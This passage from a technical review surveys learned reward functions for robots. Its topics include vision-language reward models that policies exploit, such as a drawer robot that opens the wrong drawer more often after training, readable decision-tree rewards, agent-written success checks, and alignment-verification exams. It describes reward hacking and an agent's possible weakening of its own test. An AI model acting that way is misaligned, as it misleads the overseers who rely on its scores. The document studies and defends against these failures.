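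The method did well in the researchers' simulations. In one, a policy sets insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy's true score was −72.6 (in thousands). Training on the proxy alone lowered the score to −599, while training with the penalty raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. A penalty that compared only the choice of dose in each situation gave −74.8, no better than the base policy, because slightly smaller doses can add up to a very different glucose level. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which would be harder for a manufacturer to find without knowing the true reward.

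Tien and colleagues had tried a similar penalty on their learned rewards, but it made performance worse because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too. They trained the network that measured the departure only once, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues kept updating theirs as the policy changed, which may explain the different results. Tien and colleagues also collected new comparisons from the robot's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, but the policy remained poor even though the reward's accuracy stayed high.

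### Reward models that watch video

Many robotics teams now use vision-language models, which take video and a written instruction, to score a robot's attempts. One model can score many tasks, so engineers don't have to collect comparisons for each. But it can make basic mistakes about what happened:

- *RoboReward* (2026) describes errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots. It gave a perfect score to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to place it, and two points out of five to one that had opened a drawer correctly.
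- *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) finds that rewording the instruction can change the verdict on the same attempt.
- *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model asked for a yes-or-no verdict accepted too many failures. Counting an attempt as successful only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives.

Policies do exploit such errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learning to assemble a nut collected more and more reward from a vision-language model without completing the task. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks using only a model's scores. With GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest general models, the robots learned fewer than 10 tasks and often achieved high scores without succeeding. With the researchers' own model, trained partly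 on videos of failed and clumsy attempts, the robots learned 24 tasks. Better training data can evidently help, but the robots still failed at the other 16.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is harder to spot than a robot that never succeeds. They took a robot policy that could sometimes open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it further on scores from Robometer, a reward model built for robots. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a change within the margin of error. RoboReward-8B, another robot reward model, had the same fault.

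Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, because it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But in most failures the robot achieves little, which makes them easy to recognise. When successes are compared only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure is 54 per cent, barely better than chance. In a related set of attempts, Robometer's test for success accepted 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures and only 73 per cent of real successes.

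Training made both outcomes more common because both scored far above the average attempt. In the idealised case that Luo and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(score / k) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller k means stronger training. With k = 0.5, and every attempt given its group's average score, the formula comes close to what happened:

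| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | exp(score / 0.5) | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% | 47.6% |

The reward model scored the right drawer slightly higher than the wrong one on average, but this did little to prevent the error because attempts at the wrong drawer mostly replaced attempts that scored only 0.18.

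The problem also appeared on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each type of training. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials. This rate was 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's record. In a home, a robot making the same kind of mistake could fetch someone else's medicine even as its overall success rate goes up.

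Luo and colleagues turned the explanation into a check engineers can run before training. They label a few hundred attempts by the original policy and flag the reward if a named type of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, in seven of them before training. They also found a fix for robots trained in simulation. After each attempt, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, redraws the video and scores that version. A robot then gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points.

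The check needs examples of the failure from the original policy, so its use for assistive robots is limited. The original policy here opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven, which provided those examples. If a feeding arm has never gone behind the head before training, there are no scores to compare.

### What would count as acceptance evidence

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and argue that the evidence needed to trust a score should depend on how engineers use it. Average accuracy may be enough for ranking finished policies, but a robot that trains on the score may find and exploit even a rare error. The accuracy figures in the survey all come from attempts that were not selected to expose such errors.

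One proposed measure scores the policy before and after training, using both the reward it trained on and a panel of other checkers. If the training reward rises by 0.4 and the panel's score by 0.1, the panel's scores confirm a quarter of the gain. But a panel can share the reward's mistakes. RoboReward-8B gave the right and wrong drawers the same average score, 0.95, so it could not have exposed Robometer's error. Some of the evidence has to come from people or direct measurements, such as which drawer moved.

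For a feeding arm, a manufacturer would therefore need more than the reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons. A reasonable set of tests would be:

1. Name the outcomes and hazards without reference to the learned reward, including spilled food, excessive force and a spoon behind the head.
2. Before training, compare the reward's average scores for each type of failure that the arm already makes.
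3. Train several policies on the reward in simulation and count each outcome separately, since a rising success rate can hide a rising hazard.
4. Have people judge attempts from before and after training, and check whether the reward makes more errors on the later ones.
5. Search deliberately for dangerous movements that score highly, starting with positions that are rare in the data.

The manufacturer would have to repeat the tests when it reuses the reward to train a new policy. McKinney, Duan and colleagues show in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can fail when engineers use it to train another policy from scratch. Good results with the first policy therefore don't establish that the reward is right.

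A fixed limit on movement, like those on the exoskeletons, could keep the spoon out of the space behind the head. It would not stop the arm from spilling food or giving the wrong medicine, because both can happen within any safe range of movement.

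## Learned rewards written as decision trees or program code

The feeding arm's reward was a neural network, so an engineer could not tell by inspecting it that it favoured a spoon behind the head. Several research groups have learned rewards in forms that people can read before a robot trains on them. One form is a small decision tree, in which yes-or-no questions about the situation lead to a leaf with a reward. Another is program code that applies conditions to measurements.

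### A small tree with a fault in it

Suppose a feeding arm earns a reward every tenth of a second from this tree:

1. Is the spoon more than 1 cm in front of the lips? If yes, go to question 2. If no, go to question 3.
2. Is it more than 20 cm in front of them? If yes, the reward is 0. If no, it is 3.
3. Is the spoon tilted by more than 15 degrees? If yes, the reward is 1. If no, it is 10.

The 10-point leaf covers every level spoon that isn't in front of the lips, including one 30 cm behind the head, even though the tree looks like a sensible description of feeding. A reviewer can find the fault by looking for the worst situation that leads to each leaf. Software can also check which leaves a named hazard can reach. For example, a spoon more than 3 cm past the lips can reach only the leaves worth 1 and 10, so it can earn the highest reward in the tree. This check covers every possible situation,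 unlike testing a neural network on examples.

An engineer could add a fourth question that gives 0 when the spoon is more than 3 cm past the lips, but the arm would still learn to leave the spoon in the mouth. Over ten seconds, it would collect 1,000 points for keeping a level spoon in the mouth, but only 200 + 240 = 440 for taking it out after two seconds and waiting nearby. Each leaf looks reasonable by itself, and a reader would notice the problem only by adding up the rewards for whole movements.

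### Growing a tree from comparisons

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, learned rewards of this kind for flying a simulated jet. The researchers, from the University of Bristol and the aerospace company Thales, set three tasks: flying in formation with a second jet, chasing it as it turns at random, and approaching a runway. A hand-written formula took the place of a pilot and chose the better flight in each pair. The tree grows from these choices in four stages:

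1. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the choices into an estimated total reward for each flight.
2. The program divides each total equally among the moments of the flight. A leaf's reward is the average over all the moments that fall into it.
3. The program tries splitting each leaf on every named quantity, such as altitude or distance, at many thresholds. It keeps the split that most reduces the number of choices the tree predicts wrongly, and repeats this until no single split helps.
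4. It then removes splits that contribute too little, because every leaf counts against the tree.

For example, a popular flight of 20 moments might have an estimated total of 18, or 0.9 per moment, and an unpopular flight of the same length might have a total of 4, or 0.2 per moment. A leaf with six moments from the first flight and two from the second gets (6 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.725. The arithmetic is easy to trace, but it gives a bad moment in a good flight the same credit as the rest of that flight.

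Bewley and colleagues used 1,000 choices between 200 flights and repeated each task ten times. The table gives the median loss of performance, where 0 is as good as flying by the true formula and 1 is as bad as flying at random:

| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Landing | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The negative figure means the learned reward led to slightly better flying than the formula. The trees had about 20 leaves and lost some performance on every task. In formation flying and landing, they predicted the formula's choices more accurately than the networks did but led to worse flying. This is further evidence that accuracy on comparisons predicts behaviour poorly.

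Neither method's performance fell much until wrong answers exceeded about 20 per cent of comparisons. A program generated the errors, so the result may not apply to pilots, whose mistakes are likely to follow patterns. The later aircraft study, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), also used formulas instead of pilots. It limited trees to 100 leaves and applied a penalty of 0.005 for each leaf. If the error is measured as a share of all comparisons, a leaf is worth keeping only if it corrects at least one comparison in 200.

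### Tracing a rule back to its evidence

The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves. The true reward formula heavily penalised flying below an altitude of 50, and the tree had learned exactly that threshold. Bewley and colleagues could trace the low reward below it to 30 moments in four flights. They also found 49 comparisons between a flight that went below the threshold and one that visited the neighbouring leaf above it, and the higher flight had scored better under the formula in all 49.

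An assessor could use such a chain in a safety case to connect a rule in the reward with the judgements it is based on. The chain also shows how little evidence supports the altitude rule, which depends on four flights.

Reading the tree also exposed several faults. The ideal distance to the other jet was 20, but the tree did not distinguish between distances below 43.3. One leaf gave a high reward for being more than 73 away because its only data point was a moment from one of the best flights. The tree also used quantities that were not in the true formula. Bewley and colleagues could recognise these faults because they had the true formula for comparison, while a pilot without it would have to notice from experience that 43.3 was too far.

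Even with the correct altitude rule in the reward, the jet went below the threshold in eight of 500 test flights. A reward can discourage low flying, but the planner also relies on its own predictions of where the jet will go. A real aircraft would need a separate altitude limit, much as the exoskeletons needed fixed limits on torque.

### A fault that ordinary tests miss

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, used decision trees that can be trained like neural networks. Each question in the tree gives a probability of going left or right rather than a definite answer, so training can adjust all the questions at once in small steps. The trained tree's reward can be either the average of all its leaves, weighted by their probabilities, or the reward of the most likely leaf. Only the second option gives a person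 a short chain of decisions to follow.

Kalra and Brown's clearest result comes from CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The true reward is 1 for every step in which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre. Kalra and Brown generated attempts with random actions and used the true reward to choose between them. The pole usually fell long before the cart reached that limit, so the choices contained very little information about the cart's position.

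The learned tree had three questions and four leaves. Its questions depended mostly on the pole's angle, and none of them marked the limits of the track. Cart position was among the inputs, so a reviewer who checked only the list of inputs would have found nothing missing. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the fault either:

| Reward used in training | Average score, cart starts near the centre | Average score, cart starts at the edge |
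|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Tree, most likely leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, average of leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |

The maximum score is 200. A policy trained on the faulty tree did as well as one trained on the true reward from the usual starting position, but it failed almost immediately when started at the edge. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment". The network had the same fault, but they could find it only by training a policy and testing it from an unusual position. They could see the fault in the tree before training a policy, although a reader would still have to know that the cart's position mattered.

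### When the questions are hard to read

The advantage shrinks when the inputs are images. Kalra and Brown also used grids where each square shows a handwritten digit whose value is the reward. For digits 0 to 3, a tree with three questions, using the most likely leaf, reached 95 per cent of the best possible return, compared with 99.5 per cent for a neural network. Heat maps of the pixels showed roughly how each question separated the digits.

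The tree for digits 0 to 9 had 15 questions and 16 leaves. It reached 93 per cent, or 97 per cent when all the leaves were averaged, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to interpret. The jet's tree had 17 leaves but was readable because each question was about one named quantity. Each question in the digit tree is a weighted sum of 784 pixels plus a constant, so the 15 questions contain 11,775 trained numbers. The number of leaves is therefore a poor guide to whether a person can read a tree.

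Accuracy suffered more on two Atari video games. The scores below leave out the best and worst quarter of results, and each tree figure is the better of two training variants:

| Game | Tree, most likely leaf | Tree, average of leaves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

The version a person can follow scored worst in both games. Kalra and Brown suspect that choosing a single leaf makes the reward too sparse to learn from.

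The trees were still useful for finding faults. To interpret each question in a tree, Kalra and Brown looked at the game images it was most and least likely to send down the left branch. In Beam Rider, the tree gave the full reward when a shot was about to hit an enemy ship, but nothing once the ship exploded in a yellow flash. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently failed to distinguish the two flashes. Policies trained on the tree's reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Policies trained on the neural network's reward did the same, but nobody could have predicted that behavior by reading the network.

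These results support using a tree as a diagnostic tool even when it is too inaccurate to control the robot. An engineer could train a tree and a network on the same comparisons and use the tree to look for gaps in the data. However, the network might have faults of its own, so finding no problems in the tree would not show that the network has none.

### Checking the reasons for a reward

Another approach keeps the original reward and tests explanations of it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car trained on data from drivers who stop for people walking dogs. The data contain no dogs on their own, so several reward functions fit equally well. One rewards stopping only for people with dogs, another for people or dogs, and a third for any object, including a plastic bag.

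The tester picks a situation from the training data, such as a pedestrian with a dog. The program shows the reward for that situation and a number for how much each feature contributes to it. If "dog" contributes almost nothing, the tester can reject the explanation. The program then shows an explanation from another reward that fits the data, and the tester chooses the better of the two. The program updates its estimate of the reward and repeats the tests until the reward passes them all. Without having seen a situation with a lone dog, the tester can thus discover that the car might not stop for one.

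For a reward that is a weighted sum, Mahmud and colleagues prove that one exact explanation from the tester determines all the weights. But a tester who could state the exact weights would have no need to learn them. It is more realistic to ask the tester to choose between explanations. If the explanations differ at random, each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices rule out about 99 per cent of them. In the experiments, reaching the best accuracy took 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

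In simulation, the corrected rewards led to much better behaviour in most cases. In the dog-walking task, the average penalty fell from 4.19 to 2.01, compared with 2.00 under the true reward. In a route-planning task, it fell from 6.20 to 4.41, compared with 3.58. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not produce these improvements, because accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories for weighted sums and 1,024 for networks.

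The type of explanation also mattered. A saliency map shows how strongly a feature affects the reward, but not whether the feature raises or lowers it. With saliency maps, the penalty in the dog-walking task rose to 15.6, far worse than with no explanations. The program had learned that dogs were important, but not whether to stop for them or seek them out.

Mahmud and colleagues measured the quality of the corrected rewards but not how often the tests caught a wrong one. No people acted as testers, and the theory assumes that every answer is correct. The results therefore show what accurate feedback on explanations could achieve, but a tired or hurried engineer might approve an explanation that a perfect tester would reject.

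### Success checks that coding agents write

Program code can combine more kinds of measurement than a small decision tree can, and language models can now write it. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used coding agents, language models that write and run programs, to improve robot arms in a laboratory. Before training starts, an agent writes a check that returns 1 when an attempt succeeds and 0 when it fails. People provide a few minutes of examples of success and failure, and set targets for speed and accuracy.

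For putting a pin into a 4 mm hole, the check combines three measurements: whether the tip lines up with the hole in the camera image, how far down the arm has moved, and how much force it senses. For a zip tie, the image model SAM3 finds the strap and the head, and the code tests whether the strap passes through the head. The code uses two camera angles because a strap behind the head can appear to pass through it when seen from only one.

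If each camera wrongly accepted 10 per cent of failures and their errors were independent, requiring both to agree would reduce the false positive rate to 1 per cent. But glare or a mistake in SAM3 could cause errors in both at once, and the rate could then stay close to 10 per cent. Requiring agreement also rejects more real successes. If each camera independently missed 5 per cent of them, the combined check would miss nearly 10 per cent.

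Xiao and colleagues also set aside some labelled examples for evaluation. The agent may study the check's failures on them, but it may not train on them or change how the program computes the score. Once the check is finished, the agents that train the robot cannot edit it. These are sensible precautions against an agent improving its results by weakening the test. However, the examples predate training, and a trained robot may fail in new ways, as the drawer-opening robot did when it opened the wrong drawer more often.

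False positives also weaken the final result. In the pin task, the agents had to reach 50 successes in a row. A robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of doing this if the check is perfect. If the check counts half of all failures as successes, the chance rises to 28 per cent.

A reviewer can see from the code that it tests alignment, depth and force, but not how SAM3 decides which pixels belong to the strap, so SAM3 needs testing like any other neural network. The check measures only whether the task succeeded. Xiao and colleagues handle safety separately, with fixed limits on movement and grip force, and a care robot would need the same separation.

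### Weights that depend on the situation

A fixed list of weights can be easy to read but wrong when circumstances change. For example, a robot should keep away from a hot stove but can pass over a cold one. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) keep the weights the same and adjust the features, producing what they call calibrated features.

Suppose the reward is 2 × stove clearance + 1 × progress, with both measured from 0 to 1. The robot can take a short path over the stove or a longer one around it:

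| Path | Clearance | Progress | Reward, stove hot | Reward, stove off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the stove | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Around the stove | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

When the stove is off, the calibrated clearance is 1 everywhere, so the robot chooses the short path. The robot learns this calibration from people who compare two situations and say in which one it respects a single feature better, or that there is no difference. In tests with simulated users, this method reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with a tenth as many comparisons of overall preference. That count excludes 100 to 300 earlier questions for each method.

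Twelve people then taught a robot how far a utensil should stay from a person and from a stove. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the originals, with little further improvement after 50 questions. For distance from a person, only six of the 12 shared a general preference, so one adjustment would not have suited everyone.

The reward still has one weight per feature, but each calibrated feature is itself a small neural network, so a reviewer who approves only the weights has approved only part of the reward. With the 23 measurements used in the simulations, each network has about 2,900 trained parameters. The networks are small enough to plot, and the participants judged them through a graphical display. Such plots can reveal faults like the one in a simulation where the robot still treated distance from the stove as important when the stove was off.

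### Whether people find the faults

Most of these experiments relied on researchers who already knew the true reward to read the learned one. A manufacturer would have to rely on engineers, clinicians or users who know only roughly what the robot should do.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give users more help by having the robot point out what their demonstrations may have left unclear. If someone demonstrating how to carry a cup always keeps it upright but passes a laptop at very different distances, the program infers that the demonstrations may not show how much the laptop matters. It then names that feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a user study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative new demonstrations when the robot named the uncertain feature than when they had no guidance or only watched the robot.

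This suggests that people can help correct a reward when they know where to look, which is easier than finding a fault unaided. The method may miss a gap if a feature hardly varied during the demonstrations, because it treats low variation as a sign the person was paying attention to that feature.

Other work tests whether people understand a reward. In 2021, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* reported that there was no comprehensive comparison of ways to explain rewards and proposed one. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants were told which features a reward used, shown demonstrations and asked to predict the robot's behaviour in new places. This tests understanding better than asking whether an explanation seems clear, since someone may know every weight and still predict the wrong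 path.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) explains a reward by comparing a robot's movement with an alternative it could have made. The comparisons were informative but did not give a complete understanding of the reward, and the study left tests with people for later work. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answer ten preference questions for each of two tasks, with explanations in some conditions. The experiment measures how good the learned reward is and how easy people find the questions.

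A manufacturer could measure how often people detect a wrong reward by planting known faults in some rewards, leaving others correct and asking reviewers to sort them. The correct ones are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything will find every fault. The test should also be large, because if a reviewer found 16 of 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent.

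## A driving test for a robot's values

A reviewer may miss a fault in a learned reward, and some rewards are too complex for anyone to read. An assessor could instead give the robot a short exam, like a driving test. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) worked out when such an exam can prove that a robot's objective agrees with a person's, and how few questions it needs.

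They define agreement by the behaviour a reward leads to. For each state s, they take the highest total reward that any policy could earn from there, scored by the person's own reward function, and subtract what the robot's policy π would earn on the same scale. The robot is ε-aligned if

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

When ε = 0, the robot does as well as possible by the person's standards wherever it starts. Different rewards can meet this definition, so it doesn't matter that many fit the same behaviour. The definition applies to one environment at a time.

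An exam can go wrong by passing a misaligned robot or failing an aligned one. Brown and colleagues look for the smallest set of questions that keeps both error rates below chosen limits for any robot that takes the exam.

### From preferences to inequalities

Suppose a hospital delivery robot's reward is a weighted sum of two features:

reward = w₁ × metres of progress + w₂ × seconds within 1 m of a person

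A member of staff compares three pairs of trajectories. Subtracting the features of the rejected trajectory from those of the preferred one gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive 10 m along an empty corridor | Stay still | 10w₁ > 0 |
| 2 | Wait for someone to pass and cover 4 m | Squeeze past and cover 6 m, with 1 second close to them | −2w₁ − w₂ > 0 |
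| 3 | Cover 10 m, with 2 seconds close to someone | Stay still | 10w₁ + 2w₂ > 0 |

On a graph of w₁ against w₂, each inequality allows the points on one side of a line through the origin. The three allowed areas overlap in a wedge. Inside it, progress has a positive weight, and the penalty for a second close to someone equals the reward for 2 to 5 metres of progress.

The first question is redundant. The second inequality requires w₂ to be below −2w₁ and the third requires it to be above −5w₁, which is possible only if w₁ is positive. For larger exams, a linear program does the same check by searching for weights that violate one inequality but satisfy all the others. If there are none, the assessor can drop that question.

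Putting two robots' weights into the inequalities gives:

| Robot's weights (w₁, w₂) | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −7) | 20 | 3 | 6 | Passes |
| (3, −3) | 30 | −3 | 24 | Fails |

The second robot would squeeze past people. A robot with both weights at zero could behave in any way. It would also fail, because it scores 0 on every question.

Three hand-picked questions prove alignment only if they cover every decision the robot will face. Brown and colleagues therefore derive the questions from the person's best policy. For each state and action, they compute Φ(s, a), the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a and follows the best policy from then on. Wherever a is a best action and b is not, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

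w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

If all these inequalities hold, the person's best policy is also best under the robot's reward, because changing any of its actions would not raise the robot's score. Every action the person would reject scores strictly lower for the robot, so none of the robot's best policies includes one. The inequalities are sufficient but not necessary for alignment, so an aligned robot can fail the test.

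The proof doesn't carry over to another building. Suppose the member of staff would give up 3 metres of progress to avoid spending a second close to someone, and the robot that passed the test would give up 3.5. If squeezing past someone in a new corridor takes one second and gains 3.2 metres, the member of staff would want the robot to do it, but the robot would wait.

### What the assessor can find out

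The guarantee depends on what access the assessor has to the robot:

| Access | Questions needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | 1 | Exact |
| Ask for the reward in chosen states | At most one per feature | Exact |
| Ask which of two trajectories scores higher | Enough to confine the weights to the allowed region | Exact |
| Watch the robot's actions | No finite number is enough | None for exact alignment |

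The first three rows assume that the robot always takes the action with the highest total reward and that its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. A robot with the right weights but a poor planner would pass these exams and could still hit a person.

The last row follows from a short proof. A robot that acts partly at random may happen to choose well every time someone watches. For example, if it makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time in some state, it has a 37 per cent chance of making none in 100 observations of that state. Reducing that chance to below 5 per cent takes 299 observations, and the assessor would have to make that many for every state.

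Brown and colleagues therefore tested three shortcuts for choosing which states to watch. They ran them on random grid worlds with misaligned robots, along with the exams that read the weights or ask for preferences, which made no mistakes:

- **States from the inequalities:** This gave a short exam, but it passed some misaligned robots.
- **States along trajectories that would teach the reward well:** This was almost perfectly accurate but needed more questions.
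- **States where the best action is much better than the average one:** This needed by far the most questions, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward was no more complicated.

In *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, Bharadhwaj (2021) proposes a less formal exam. Human auditors mark each stretch of a robot's behaviour as acceptable or not, and the buyer sees the percentage marked acceptable for each task. Bharadhwaj says the full proposal isn't practical yet, partly because people would also have to supervise the robot's training for hours or days. The percentage doesn't show how serious the failures were, since a robot that scores 87 per cent could have been either clumsy or dangerous in the rest of its behaviour.

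### Two questions for every environment

One result in *Value Alignment Verification* seems to avoid the restriction to a single environment. If the tester can invent environments, two questions can establish ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function.

In both invented environments, the robot can either stay in its current state for good or take a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. Suppose the person's reward for the current state is 0.6, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. With ε = 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the permitted error is ε × (1 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.02. In the first environment, the gamble leads to the best state 58 per cent of the time, and the robot should stay. In the second, it leads there 62 per cent of the time, and the robot should gamble. If the robot does both, its own reward for the current state must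 lie between 0.58 and 0.62. This range contains the robot's indifference point, the quantity that the driving audit calculated from published formulas.

However, the robot must give its choice in every state to answer each "question", so with 1,000 states the two questions require nearly 2,000 choices. The tester also has to change how the world works, which is possible in software but not with a physical robot in a hospital.

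### Six questions about driving

People can rarely write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues also built exams from people's choices. A person compares pairs of driving trajectories, and a program estimates their weights from the answers. The program then removes duplicate questions, questions whose two trajectories differ by less than ε in estimated value, and redundant questions, and uses the rest as the exam.

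The best exams classified every test reward correctly when a simulated person answered from a hidden reward function. One of them had only six questions, selected from 100 answers. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

This experiment used a fairly lenient standard of correctness. Brown and colleagues counted a reward as aligned if it gave the right answers to all the sufficiently clear questions in a pool of more than 1,000 that the same program had generated. The result therefore shows that six questions can replace a much longer questionnaire, but not that a car with that reward would drive well.

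A pilot study used the researchers' own choices, and its best exam was right 72 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because they had aimed for a roughly equal mix of aligned and misaligned rewards. They classed a reward as aligned if a trajectory it produced seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified because it ignores situations that a sensible driver rarely gets into.

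Inconsistent answers are a serious problem for a short exam. If a person answers each of six questions wrongly 10 per cent of the time, the answer key has a 47 per cent chance of containing at least one error, and a perfectly aligned robot would then fail. Removing close calls with a larger ε helps but also lets more misaligned robots pass. In the pilot study, accuracy was highest at an ε of about 1.

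Adding random questions made the exams worse. Many of these questions compared two bad trajectories, so a robot had to rank options it would never choose, and almost no reward function passed.

### How much a policy could lose

A hospital may want to know how bad a robot's behaviour could be, given what its demonstrations leave uncertain, and a pass-or-fail exam doesn't measure that. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a robot that lifts patients out of bed. Its factory settings suit an average patient, but the next patient has a back injury. An experienced carer demonstrates the lift, and the robot's software estimates how far the factory settings could fall short of what the carer wants. If the shortfall could be too large, the software improves the robot's policy or requests more demonstrations.

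Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the calculation:

1. Draw many sets of weights at random, favouring those that make the demonstrations more probable under the Boltzmann model. The absolute values of each set add up to 1, since doubling the weights would otherwise double the loss.
2. For each set, compute the best possible total reward and subtract the total that the robot's policy would earn.
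3. Sort these losses and report a high percentile, such as the 95th.
4. Move slightly further up the list to allow for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 samples, their formula picks the 961st loss instead of the 950th.

Suppose the delivery robot can squeeze past someone, which gains 2 metres and puts it close to them for 1 second, or wait. Demonstrations have left the penalty for closeness uncertain:

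| Penalty for 1 second, in metres of progress | Samples | Loss from squeezing past | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 170 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 30 | 0.67 | 0 |

In the second row, the weights are 0.25 and −0.75. Squeezing past then scores 2 × 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.25 and waiting scores 0, so the loss is 0.25.

At the 95th percentile, the formula picks the 961st loss, which is 0.25 for squeezing past and 0.50 for waiting, so a robot that minimises this bound squeezes past. At the 99th percentile, it picks the 995th loss, which is 0.67 for squeezing past and still 0.50 for waiting, so the robot waits. The engineer who sets the percentile therefore decides whether the robot squeezes past people in corridors or waits for them. The 95th percentile also does not measure how large the losses above it are.

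### One demonstration or 23,146

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grid worlds with eight types of terrain, using perfect demonstrations of 100 steps each. In one test, the 95th-percentile bound exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. It was at or above the true loss in 98 per cent of cases. An older statistical bound needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the new bound was after a single demonstration.

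The older bound was easy to beat because it gave the user no information. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 20 points, but the older bound was 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine.

The test also suited the new method, because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same distribution the program started with, and the demonstrator behaved almost exactly as the program assumed. When they made 20 per cent of the demonstrator's actions random, the result depended on a setting that controls how much weight the program gives the demonstrations. The bounds stayed accurate with values up to 10, but at 50 they were often below the true loss. Earlier research had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations.

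In a driving simulator, they used one demonstration of safe driving to rank three policies. The comparison method looks at how often the policy and the demonstrator encounter each feature, then assumes the weights that make the difference look worst:

| Policy | Average collisions | 95th-percentile bound | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
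| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The new bound ranks the policies correctly, while the comparison method puts the safe policy last because the demonstrator changed lanes at random and the safe policy mostly stayed in one. But the new bounds for a car with no collisions and one with nearly 14 differ by only 0.24. Someone who saw only the second car's bound of 1.09 could not tell that the car ignores traffic.

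### When to stop demonstrating

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the bound to decide when a robot has seen enough. They replaced the raw loss with a ratio that is easier to interpret:

regret = (best total − robot's total) / (best total − total from acting at random)

The robot stops requesting demonstrations when the 95th percentile of this ratio falls below a threshold. Trinh and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. Older bounds would have required about 1.6 million demonstrations for a threshold of 0.1 and 65,000 for 0.5.

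They compared the method with two simpler stopping rules. One stops when several demonstrations in a row leave the policy unchanged. It often stopped too early, because similar demonstrations can leave a bad policy unchanged. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy reproduces them all. It was accurate but needed more demonstrations.

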